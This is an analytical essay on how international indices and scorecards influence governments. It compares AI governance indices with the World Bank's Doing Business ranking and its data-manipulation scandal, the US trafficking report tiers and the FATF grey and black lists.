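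In a large table, many countries can also claim first place within a smaller group. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *مصر تتصدر الدول العربية في حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي المسؤول* reported that Egypt, ranked 48th in the world, leads the Arab countries. Premium Times calls South Africa second in Africa, which is true only if one leaves out Egypt and Morocco (63rd).

### First of 135 and 28th of 40

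The *Global Index on Responsible AI* and the *Global Index for AI Safety* rank Norway and Saudi Arabia in opposite orders. Norway is first in the 2026 edition of the responsible AI index, with 74.20 points, but 28th of 40 in the safety index. Saudi Arabia is 67th in the responsible AI index and 11th in the safety index.

The dates differ by more than a year, but most of the disagreement surely comes from what each index counts. The safety index rewards countries for having a safety institution or a leading AI company, whereas the Center's covers workers' rights, children, gender and the environment. A country with strong rights protections and no frontier developer could do well on the Center's index and badly on the safety index.

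Both ranks could be right, but their disagreement weakens the pressure either index puts on governments. A government with a poor result in one index can quote the other, and few voters will check whether "responsible AI" and "AI safety" mean the same thing. An official who wants to copy a country with good safety practice also can't tell from these two ranks whether to consult Norway or Saudi Arabia.

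Governments can also ask an index's publisher to raise their numbers. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field, credited South Korea with five notable AI models when it was published on 13 April 2026. Ten days later, South Korea's science ministry announced that Stanford would raise the count to eight, after the ministry had asked it to check again, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. The new total included all five models in a government-sponsored programme. Stanford may have missed some models, in which case the ministry improved the data. But governments will check much harder for errors that hurt them than for errors in their favour, so such corrections will tend to push scores up.

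### An index that is not meant as a ranking

The OECD (2026) published the technical paper for the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026. The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators and covers only OECD member countries, so it leaves out China, India and Nigeria. Its five components are research and development, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. They follow the recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI Principles, a set of standards that member governments adopted in 2019.

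The OECD states on its page for the index that it does not intend to rank countries or prescribe policies. But the index is a composite, so anyone can rank countries by their total scores. The OECD plans to update the index every year and warns that year-to-year changes need careful interpretation because the indicators and data may change. A similar warning would have been useful alongside Nigeria's 42-place change in rank.

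The OECD has an unusual advantage as a publisher because its staff presented the method and results to a working party on AI governance five times during development. Governments that had a say in the method will find it harder to dismiss the results, but they also had a chance to object to indicators that would embarrass them, and some may have done so.

The OECD.AI Index is a weak guide to safety. It has no safety component, and more investment in AI research can raise a country's score whether or not anyone tests the resulting models. It also seems to mix inputs with outputs, which the OECD's own handbook on composite indices advises against. The OECD's *AI Policy Toolkit* page describes the index as a measure of what policies produce, such as investment and research, but the index's page says it focuses on policies and institutions.

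### Examples to copy, without a score

The OECD intends officials to use the index together with its AI Policy Toolkit, which it released around its ministerial meeting in June 2026. An official first spends 15 to 30 minutes answering questions about one of six policy areas, such as data governance or skills. The possible answers are "no/don't know", "planned", "in progress" and "yes/implemented", and the Toolkit uses them to list gaps without giving a score. It then searches a database of about 2,300 policy initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions for examples that address those gaps.

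If a ministry finds that it has an AI strategy and a national AI body but no formal oversight, the Toolkit shows it up to three oversight schemes, from its own region where possible, or up to ten from the whole world. Where appropriate, it also lists an organisation or official to contact, so the ministry can ask the people who run a scheme for details that a score leaves out.

Officials asked for a tool without scores. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* summarises workshops and interviews in which they repeatedly wanted guidance without a ranking or strict compliance, and Latin American participants asked that an unanswered section not imply failure. Governments would naturally rather not be graded, but they also have a good reason to prefer this design. The OECD keeps the answers private, so a ministry can admit to a gap without embarrassing its country. In effect, the OECD uses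 separate instruments to compare countries and to help them learn, which avoids much of the conflict between those aims.

The Toolkit has three weaknesses as a way to spread safety practice. Governments submit the examples voluntarily, and the OECD does not check whether the policies worked. Three language models judge whether each document is relevant, and analysts review the doubtful cases, but a relevant policy can still be useless. Governments that copy from such a list are closer to emulating others than to learning what works. The OECD plans to add factsheets on good practice, which may help.

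The Toolkit also leaves a policy out of the questionnaire if the database holds no relevant material on it. The OECD publishes a list of the missing policies so that it can fill the gaps, but a ministry working through the questions won't see those policies. This matters for frontier AI because some of the most useful practices are new and few countries have tried them.

Finally, the Toolkit is only loosely connected to the index. Its six areas don't match the index's five components, so a country can't go directly from a low score to a set of relevant examples. The emerging economies that valued the questionnaire most in the interviews are also mostly outside the OECD, so they have no index score to prompt them to use it.

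The Toolkit is too new to have a track record, but the OECD's launch post (2026) sets a test for it. Within a year, the Toolkit's supporters should be able to point to concrete cases in which it moved a country "from principle to practice".

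## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The AI indices are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but Doing Business ran for 17 years and researchers studied it closely. The World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments, used it to compare business regulation across countries. Dozens of governments set up committees to improve their rank. The Bank closed it in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered countries' data under pressure from the Bank's leaders.

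### Fewer steps, fewer days, lower costs

Doing Business scored what the law required of a standard small or medium-sized firm. For starting a business, it counted the steps, the days, the official cost and the minimum capital the owner had to pay in. Other indicators covered matters such as building permits, credit, taxes, foreign trade and contract enforcement. Most of the information came from lawyers, judges and notaries, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). The first annual edition had five indicators for 133 countries. By the end, Doing Business had 12 indicators for 190 countries and used ten of those indicators to calculate the overall index, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

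With a few exceptions, anything that reduced the time or cost of doing business raised a country's score. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, the main study of the index's influence, note that it measured the burden of regulation on a private firm but not the benefits to everyone else. A government could therefore raise its score by abolishing a useful inspection as well as a useless one. Unions and the International Labour Organization objected that the index neglected workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour components.

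The World Bank put its first Doing Business data online in 2002, published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and ranked every country from 2006. Its staff openly stated the purpose in 2005: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". In 2013 a review panel, set up after China complained about its rank, recommended dropping the rankings, but the Bank kept them.

Little money depended directly on a country's score, although the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the indicators to choose which countries to fund. Governments cared mostly because they thought investors and voters were watching. The index received 65 per cent of the online media mentions that Doshi and colleagues found for eight such indices between 2010 and 2017.

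### Before and after countries were ranked

Doshi and colleagues tested whether governments cut red tape faster once the full ranking existed. They compared the four measures for starting a business in 134 countries before 2006 with the same measures from 2006 on. They controlled for national income, economic growth, political system, World Bank loans and fixed differences between countries. Since red tape was already declining, they ran a second version of the model that also controlled for a steady yearly trend.

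| Measure | Change from 2006 | Change from 2006, beyond the existing trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −10% | 0% |
| Cost | −11% | −5% |
| Steps | −3.5% | −2% |
| Days | −8% | −3% |

Once the model includes the trend, only the falls in cost and steps are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, but these are first-year effects that would accumulate, because each year's value in the model depends partly on the previous year's. A 5 per cent cut in cost would grow to about 15 per cent, and a 2 per cent cut in steps to about 9 per cent, which is less than one step in a country that required eight.

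The Bank ranked all countries at the same time, so there is no unranked group to compare them with. If something else sped up deregulation around 2006, it would look like an effect of the ranking. But some governments probably reacted to the data and partial lists before 2006, which would make the change in pace around that year smaller than the ranking's true effect. In 2002, 13 per cent of countries required fewer than six steps to start a business, and by 2014 half did. The ranking seems to explain only a small part of that change.

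Officials' statements and actions suggest a stronger influence. An Indonesian minister said that a regulation "was made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". Vladimir Putin set Russia the goal of rising from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Albania's government asked the Bank to review a draft law on protecting investors, and parliament passed it a month later. These cases show that the ranking affected particular decisions but can't show how many reforms would have happened without it.

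### Reform committees

By 2015, more than 50 governments had a committee that used the Doing Business indicators to help plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in the others. Their reforms were also followed by larger rises in the ranking, about 1.03 places per reform compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees helped governments pick reforms with the ranking in mind.

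The two groups started with similar rankings, income and World Bank loans, which makes the comparison more convincing. But there is no record of when each government set up its committee. A government that badly wanted to climb the ranking would probably have both created a committee and passed more reforms, so the committee may not have caused the reforms.

It is also unclear whether the reforms that raised a country's ranking most were the ones that firms most needed. Doshi and colleagues compare the problem to teaching to the test but do not settle how good the reforms were. They looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it, although they mention that critics had accused Georgia of it. Georgia had set out to rise from 100th place to the top 20 in two years.

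### The experiment with investors

Countries with better rankings attract more foreign investment, but that could be because they are better places to invest. To isolate the effect of the ranking, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States, all with more than five years' experience.

Each investor read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: 7 per cent growth, 6 per cent inflation, 10 per cent unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. The investors then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on a scale from 1 to 7.

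Compared with investors who saw a rank of 130, those who saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher, and those who saw no rank gave ratings about 0.98 points higher. The difference between seeing a rank of 30 and seeing no rank was only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. So a bad rank put investors off much more than a good one attracted them. The harm from a bad rank is somewhat uncertain, though, because the 0.98-point difference shrinks to 0.59 and is only weakly significant after adjusting for the investors' experience, strategy and other characteristics.

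The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since a rank stands out when it is one of only five facts, while real investors can also look up a country's courts, taxes and competitors. Doshi and colleagues stress that they did not show that better rankings increase investment. But reputational pressure may work if ministers simply believe that better rankings do.

### India's campaign to reach the top 50

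The unnamed economy was India, where Narendra Modi had made the ranking a political issue. In his 2013 campaign for prime minister, he blamed the governing party for India's poor position. After winning in 2014, he promised to raise India from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th.

About a month after he announced the plan, the responsible department published 46 proposals that closely matched the Bank's indicators. Doshi and colleagues list many reforms that followed, such as putting licence applications online and cutting the time to register a business from 27 days to one. With the Bank's help, the national government also scored India's states on a 98-point plan. The states held meetings to share what had worked, and politicians used the results against each other. During an election in Bihar, the finance minister attacked the state's leader because Bihar had come 21st while Modi's home state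 of Gujarat had come first.

In the edition published in October 2017, India climbed 30 places and entered the top 100 for the first time. Modi celebrated with a major speech, which the Bank's chief executive attended. His main opponent, Rahul Gandhi, suggested asking the Indian people whether doing business had become easier.

The Indian case is the best evidence that a ranking can reach voters, officials and local governments at once. It is weaker evidence that the ranking led to more reform overall, because Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer anyway and that the index influenced which reforms he chose.

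### Advice between countries

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, tried to combine the scores with advice from the members that did well. In 2009, its leaders set a target of making it 25 per cent easier to do business by 2015 in five areas of Doing Business, and gave each area one or two "champions". APEC first held seminars and workshops to exchange experience, then sent experts to study individual economies and write recommendations. *APEC's Ease of Doing Business* (Kuriyama, Zhu and Cheok, 2016) measured the results.

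| Area | Champions | Improvement, 2009–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a business | New Zealand, United States | 47.4% |
| Construction permits | Singapore | 13.9% |
| Getting credit | Japan | 10.1% |
| Trading across borders | Singapore, and at first Hong Kong | 1.4% |
| Enforcing contracts | South Korea | 0.4% |
| Average | | 14.6% |

APEC therefore missed its target by a wide margin. The area of starting a business accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total improvement, and the other four areas improved by an average of only 6.5 per cent.

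Even the success with starting a business partly continued an earlier trend. The average time fell from 28.5 days to 14.8 over the six years, or about 10 per cent a year. It had already fallen by 26 per cent between 2005 and 2009, or about 7 per cent a year. The plan may have contributed to the faster pace, and Kuriyama and colleagues report that APEC improved more than the rest of the world. But they don't compare economies that received advice with similar ones that did not, so we can't tell how much the advice mattered.

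Singapore advised on both construction permits and trade, with very different results, which suggests that the quality of the champion was not the main obstacle. A plausible explanation, from Kuriyama and colleagues, is that a city or a single branch of government can often simplify registration or permits, whereas reforms to trade and the courts may need approval from several branches. In some countries, judges may also see a government's plan for the courts as interference. Learning how another country does something is much more useful to an official who has the power to do the same.

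Indonesia is the clearest example of a country learning from abroad. According to APEC, it received a study recommending that it stop requiring founders to pay in a minimum amount of capital, and then changed its rules. This example is more specific than any claim made so far about learning from the AI indices.

APEC kept the approach in its second plan, for 2016 to 2018, but set a less ambitious target of 10 per cent and put more emphasis on advice tailored to each economy. APEC (2019) reported that three of the five areas passed the target, including "getting credit", which reached 20.9 per cent.

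The measurements were less precise than they looked. APEC (2012) announced an improvement of 8.2 per cent between 2009 and 2011, above its interim target of 5 per cent. The final assessment, which used a later version of the Bank's data, gives a figure of 6.1 per cent for the same period.

### What the law required and what firms reported

All these improvements are in Doing Business's own numbers, so they describe changes in the rules on paper. APEC's average time to start a business fell to 14.8 days, but this is how long the Bank's experts said the procedure should take. Firms might have waited less time or much longer.

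The World Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, which asked firms about their actual experience. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared these surveys with Doing Business. An earlier version, as summarised by Doshi and colleagues, found that the official rankings were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in countries that ranked low on construction permits got them faster than firms in higher-ranked countries, and the pattern was similar for many other indicators.

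*Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), a study of Africa, found that the Doing Business measures were "virtually uncorrelated" with firms' survey answers. The gap between law and practice was wider where the formal rules were more burdensome, because heavy rules gave officials and firms more room to make deals, and firms often paid to avoid the official process. Where a government can't or won't enforce strict rules, a firm with the right contacts may get a permit in days while another waits for months.

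*Doing business in a deals world*, by Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, takes the argument further. It says that Doing Business assumed both that firms follow the official procedure and that the responsible agencies check applications before approving them. The second assumption matters a great deal for safety. If an agency approves buildings without inspecting them, a faster permit saves the builder time, but the speed of approval has no effect on safety. An AI law that requires a regulator to review a company's tests could fail in the same way.

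These comparisons show that official times were a poor guide to differences between countries. They don't prove that the reforms achieved nothing, since a country could shorten its firms' waits and still have a misleading score. Testing whether a reform shortened waits would require surveying firms in the same country before and after it. Neither the regressions in *The Power of Ranking* nor APEC's assessment does this, so the evidence on Doing Business's effects is fairly good for rules but weak for practice.

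### How the data came to be altered

The first public scandal began in January 2018 with a dispute over whether Chile's rank had moved because the Bank had changed its method, rather than because Chile had changed its regulations. Doshi and colleagues quote critics as saying that frequent changes to the method "had the appearance of being politically motivated". Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, left that month after questioning the integrity of its research. According to Kar and colleagues, the controversy led the Bank to set up an external audit of Chile's ranking. Romer later wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had justified his concern about how easy the rankings were to manipulate.

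By then, staff had altered China's data. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe how this happened in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, and they interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents.

In 2017, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China was one of the countries whose support it needed. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that their rank of 78th did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the next edition put China at 85th. Its score had improved, but countries near it in the ranking had improved more.

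Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the Doing Business team what would happen if it added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team next considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same change would have raised other countries too.

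Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who was advising Georgieva, then worked with the team's managers to find answers that were open to reasonable dispute and could be changed with the least damage to other data. They chose three, about starting a business, legal rights and taxes. One was how many points to give a Chinese law on secured loans, which suited them because experts disagreed about the law and no other country had one like it. Together, the changes raised China's score by nearly one point and returned the country to 78th, which pushed seven other countries down a place each.

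The managers had already sent the original version to the printer when this began. Staff had collected the evidence, calculated the scores and approved the report. None of those steps protected the result from their superiors. AP reported in *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021) that Georgieva disagreed with the investigation's findings. Machen and colleagues say that nothing in their review implies improper conduct by Chinese or other government officials.

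Two years later, Jordan was first and Saudi Arabia second in a draft list of the countries that had improved most. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top, and sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms. The employee reported that Jordan's data were correct, so the team changed Saudi Arabia's data to raise its score instead. One of the changes also altered the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system, but not its rank. The Bank's reviews found improper changes to Azerbaijan's data in the same edition.

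The Bank also had a financial conflict of interest because it sold advice to the governments of countries it ranked, including Saudi Arabia. Some of these contracts aimed to improve the conditions that Doing Business measured. After Saudi Arabia's disappointing result in the 2019 edition, staff made significant efforts to give the ranking more weight in that paid work.

Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused publication. In December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for all four countries and said it would still complete the 2021 edition. The following month it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) released the firm's report and announced that it was discontinuing Doing Business, saying that trust in its research was "vital". Four days later it released an outside panel's review of the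 method, which it had commissioned to strengthen the ranking.

Doshi and colleagues had looked for governments gaming the ranking by choosing convenient reforms. The manipulation that ended the ranking took place inside the Bank, where a study of countries' reforms was unlikely to find it. The ranking's success made manipulation more likely by giving people a reason to put pressure on the Bank. Other indices, including the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index, also used Doing Business data, so a false number could affect more than one ranking.

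### B-READY, the replacement

The Bank published the first edition of Doing Business's successor, B-READY (short for Business Ready), in October 2024, covering 50 economies. The biggest change is in the data, because the Bank now surveys firms about their experience as well as asking experts about the law. B-READY gives separate scores for the rules, for the public services that help firms follow them, and for how efficiently the system works in practice. This directly answers Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's objection, since long waits now show up in the scores even where the laws are good.

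B-READY also has no overall country ranking. It publishes scores for each topic and for each of the three areas, so Modi would no longer have a single number to cite in a speech.

To prevent another scandal, the Bank has set out formal procedures for approving data and publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. Recalculation would expose a total that didn't match the underlying answers, but it might not have exposed the changes to China's score, because those were made to the answers themselves and each was defensible on its own. Outsiders would also need to see who changed an answer after the first review, and why.

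Firm surveys take time, and the Bank expects to update B-READY's data fully only every three years. It has also added countries in stages. APEC lists China, the United States and six other members for 2025, and Japan, Russia, Chile, Thailand and Brunei for 2026. APEC has adopted B-READY for its fourth plan, with 2026 as the baseline. It will assess progress in 2030 and 2035, so any evidence that B-READY helps governments improve practice is years away.

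## The US trafficking report and the FATF lists

Governments took Doing Business seriously mainly because they thought investors were watching. A bad grade in two other assessments carries a more direct threat. The US State Department grades governments on what they do about human trafficking, and a government in the lowest tier can lose American aid. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, lists countries with weak controls. Foreign banks may then charge more to deal with those countries, or stop dealing with them.

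### How the trafficking report grades countries

The State Department has published its annual Trafficking in Persons Report since 2001, under a law Congress passed in 2000. Embassy staff gather information from ministries, police and charities. The department compares each government's efforts with the law's minimum standards and gives the government one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of early grades |
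|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Meets the minimum standards | 18% |
| Tier 2 | Falls short but is making significant efforts | 50% |
| Tier 2 Watch List | Has a serious problem and must show greater efforts | 21% |
| Tier 3 | Falls short and is not making significant efforts | 11% |

The shares come from *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons 2015) and cover 1,345 grades from roughly the first decade. The grade reflects a government's efforts, not the amount of trafficking, so a government that finds more victims can cite the number in its favour. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, by contrast, more recorded incidents lower a country's score.

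Since 2004, a country's access to some American aid has depended on its grade, though humanitarian aid is exempt. A country that has spent two years in a row on the watch list must drop to Tier 3 in the third year unless it gets a waiver. Bad grades have rarely led to new sanctions because of waivers and existing sanctions.

### From grades to laws

Kelley and Simmons tested whether the report led countries to make trafficking a crime. They counted only laws that banned the trafficking of men, women and children for both sex and labour, with minimum sentences of three to five years. Their data run from 2000 to 2011, and their main models cover up to 160 countries, 107 of which passed such a law in that time.

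Fewer than 10 per cent of countries had criminalised trafficking when the monitoring began, and about 70 per cent had done so by the time of the study. The rise alone proves little, because a United Nations protocol adopted in 2000 also requires its members to criminalise trafficking. Kelley and Simmons therefore used a Cox model, which estimates how a country's characteristics change the rate at which countries without a law pass one:

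rate for a country = baseline rate × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic, such as whether the report covers the country, and a one-unit rise in x multiplies the rate by e^b. The model controls for ratification of the protocol, civil liberties, the share of women in parliament and the share of countries in the region that had already criminalised trafficking.

Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year as countries outside it. Suppose a country outside the report had a 3 per cent chance of passing such a law each year. Multiplying its rate by 3.6 would raise that chance to about 10 per cent, and its chance over five years from 14 per cent to 42 per cent.

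The effect also varied with the grade:

| Grade | Rate of criminalising, compared with countries outside the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

Countries on the watch list passed laws at about 2.6 times the rate of countries in Tier 2. A country's first downgrade to the watch list or Tier 3 had no clear effect after one year but doubled the rate by the third year, which is plausible because legislation takes time.

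The result for Tier 1 is odd, since nobody had shamed those countries. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these countries wanted to keep their good grade. Governments already preparing a law may also have tended to get good grades, in which case some of the laws credited to the report would have passed anyway. To check for this kind of bias, Kelley and Simmons looked at which countries the department included and shamed. Inclusion depended mostly on how much information was available and how serious the trafficking was. The shamed countries were on average more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them slower to reform. These checks make the finding more credible, although Kelley and Simmons accept that their statistics can't prove causation.

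There is also some evidence that laws spread between countries within a region. In the same models, if the share of a region's countries with a law rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the remaining countries would pass laws about 1.5 times as fast. The models can't show whether countries are learning from each other, copying each other or responding to the same pressure.

### Shame or the threat of sanctions

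If governments passed laws only to protect their American aid, the report would be evidence for sanctions, not scorecards. Kelley and Simmons added aid to the model and found that it made little difference by itself. They then let the effect of being in the report vary with the amount of aid. Among countries that received none, inclusion still multiplied the rate at which countries criminalised trafficking by about 2.2, though this is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Countries with more aid may have responded more strongly, but that difference was not quite significant even at 10 per cent. Countries did not receive extra aid after they criminalised trafficking, so the hope of a reward is an unlikely explanation.

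This is decent evidence that scrutiny can work without money. It is harder to tell why the worst grades had the largest effects, because embarrassment and the threat of sanctions both increase as the grade worsens. A country on the watch list risks falling to Tier 3, where it can lose aid. A government may fear a sanction even though the United States rarely imposes it.

People in the graded countries mentioned both motives. After Honduras received its 2004 grade, a Honduran newspaper urged the government to do better because the country might lose American cooperation and because it had a legal and moral duty. When Pakistan got off the watch list, its interior ministry credited its minister and said the upgrade had improved "the stature of Pakistan before the world".

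### Laws without prosecutions

Kelley and Simmons measured laws because they are relatively objective. They acknowledge that passing a law is easier than enforcing it, but argue that passing one often makes enforcement possible.

It has not yet done so in the Maldives. The country passed an anti-trafficking act in 2014, but the 2026 report, as described in Maldives Independent's *No new cases, no victims identified but Maldives escapes human trafficking downgrade* (2026), found no new prosecutions or convictions for the third year running and no identified victims in two years. Over the latest period, workers lodged 546 complaints about unpaid wages and 111 about withheld passports, which can be signs of forced labour. The labour authority settled the complaints through mediation or fines.

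After two years on the watch list, the Maldives was due to drop to Tier 3, but it got a waiver because it had put enough resources into a written plan that would count as significant effort "if implemented". Written plans had also kept it off Tier 3 in 2012 and 2013. In its questionnaire to governments for the 2026 edition, the U.S. State Department says that promises of future action don't count as efforts to meet the minimum standards, but that a written national plan may count when deciding between the watch list and Tier 3. So when the threat of a penalty is greatest, a government can put it off by writing a plan.

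Counting prosecutions would not fully solve the problem, because the numbers are easy to misread. Infobae's *EE.UU. destacó esfuerzos de El Salvador contra la trata de personas* (2026) reports that El Salvador stayed in Tier 2 even though new prosecutions fell from 504 people in 2024 to 36 in 2025, and convictions from 11 to five. The drop in prosecutions may not mean that enforcement weakened, because cases were still open against 515 earlier suspects, 494 of them alleged MS-13 gang leaders charged under the government's emergency powers. If most of the 504 people prosecuted in 2024 were among those alleged leaders, ordinary prosecutions probably rose in 2025. Investigations rose from 18 to 58, and identified victims from 27 to 152.

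### Grades bent by diplomacy

The State Department writes the report and also conducts American foreign policy, so it has reasons to grade some governments leniently and others harshly. In 2015 it raised Malaysia from Tier 3 to the watch list, two months after Malaysian police found mass graves of suspected trafficking victims near the Thai border. The United States was negotiating a Pacific trade agreement that included Malaysia, and Congress had just barred fast-track approval for trade deals with Tier 3 countries. The department denied that trade had influenced the grade.

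Hong Kong fell to Tier 3 in the 2026 edition, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rejects US downgrade to lowest tier in human trafficking report* (2026), while the Maldives received a waiver. Both had spent two consecutive years on the watch list, and enforcement alone does not easily explain the different outcomes. Hong Kong prosecuted one suspect and convicted two traffickers in 2025, and had a budget of HK$80 million for its anti-trafficking plan. The department did have grounds for a low grade, since Hong Kong has no single law against all forms of trafficking and its 12,100 screenings found nobody exploited within the territory. But the Maldives found no victims and prosecuted nobody. Hong Kong's government called the downgrade "entirely unfounded" and accused Washington of double standards, a charge that the Maldives' waiver makes harder to dismiss.

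The 2025 edition raised similar doubts. The department put Brazil and South Africa on the watch list while both governments were in open dispute with the Trump administration. Lewis and Brunnstrom, in *U.S. puts Brazil, South Africa on human trafficking watch list*, note that the stated reasons included fewer investigations and prosecutions in both countries. Those may well have been sufficient, but a reader can't tell from the grade whether they were the real reasons.

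Judith Kelley's later book, *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017), partly answers both objections. She accepts that politics affects some grades and that a law is only a first step. But she argues that the grade works as part of a longer process, in which American diplomats meet officials throughout the year, tell them what would improve the grade and help pay for training. The public grade gives both sides a reason to keep discussing the subject. *Politics by Number* supports part of this argument. Before the monitoring began, most governments did not collect trafficking data systematically or would not share it, and the yearly requests from embassies led ministries, prosecutors, border police and charities to work together on it.

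If Kelley is right, the report needs experienced staff more than sanctions. But in 2025 the State Department cut the staff of the office that produces it by 71 per cent, and that year's edition came out nearly three months late. Michael Rigas, a deputy secretary of state, told Congress that those laid off had mainly been writing reports. In remarks that PBS broadcast, he complained that single-issue offices were "often distorting our foreign policy objectives". A department spokesperson told NOTUS that it was false to assume that more staff meant better results. ATEST's *TIP Report Release Reveals Serious Perils for America’s Anti-trafficking Efforts* (2025), a statement from a coalition of anti-trafficking groups, warned that the office and the report were in danger. The 2026 edition did not come out until 8 October.

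### Evaluation by peers, followed by a list

FATF spreads the judgement among many governments, which makes it harder for any one of them to distort a result. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and nearly every country has since committed to its standards, either as a member or through a regional body. About once a decade, each country goes through a mutual evaluation, in which a team of experts from other countries and international organisations reviews its laws, visits to see how they work in practice and drafts a report. The country can comment on the draft before the member governments discuss and adopt it. These evaluations can lead to a public listing, unlike the voluntary peer reviews of countries' readiness for epidemics.

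FATF has two lists:

- The grey list is for countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to an action plan with deadlines.
- The black list is for the most serious cases. FATF asks governments to require extra checks on business with these countries and, for Iran and North Korea, to impose countermeasures as well. Myanmar is the only other country on it.

The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). FATF added two and removed two in June, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and removed four more in October, leaving 18.

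Côte d'Ivoire was one of those four, and allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes how it got off the list. FATF listed it in October 2024 and agreed a plan on supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. By June 2026 the country had substantially completed the plan. Its reforms included better access to information on company ownership, and more investigations and prosecutions. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were working and could last, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October. Côte d'Ivoire therefore had to show that its reforms worked, whereas the Maldives avoided Tier 3 with a written plan.

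### Banks as the enforcers

FATF can't fine anyone, and its recommendations are not legally binding. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that banks enforce them instead. A listing warns banks that a country is risky, and they move money elsewhere, which gives its government a reason to comply. Morse finds that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

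The size of the financial penalty is much less certain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) reports Morse's estimate that grey-listing cut bank inflows by about 15 to 16 per cent. That estimate comes from 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, only ten of which FATF had grey-listed. Kida and Paetzold's own study covers all types of capital in 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper and does not represent the Fund's views. They used a statistical technique called lasso to select the most useful control variables from a long list that included growth, interest rates and investors' appetite for risk. On average, capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when FATF grey-listed a country. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that is about $1.9 billion in a quarter.

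*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates a much smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million for the same country. The estimate is smaller partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself, and banks that see a bad evaluation coming may pull back before FATF publishes its list. They also compared inflows just before and just after publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

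Other researchers have found little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results change with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing. Banks also use many other lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers, so they may learn little from a country's place on FATF's list. Grey-listing probably costs many countries money, but no particular estimate is reliable enough for a finance minister to depend on. As with Doing Business, the fear of losing investors could change policy even if few investors would leave.

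The penalty also has little effect on a country that other sanctions have already cut off. Iran remains on the black list, and FATF was still calling on it to criminalise terrorist financing in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

### Laws that work on paper, and costs for the poor

FATF gives each country separate grades for whether its laws meet the standards and whether those laws work in practice, and the two grades can differ widely. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had found low effectiveness in 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). These countries may have copied the required laws but lack the investigators, accountants and judges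 to use them. FATF now places more emphasis on results in its evaluations and has agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity (FATF, 2026).

Nobody has shown that the lists reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui explicitly leave open whether grey-listing reduces money laundering. Kida and Paetzold even found signs that a little of the missing money had moved into informal channels, where it would be harder to trace.

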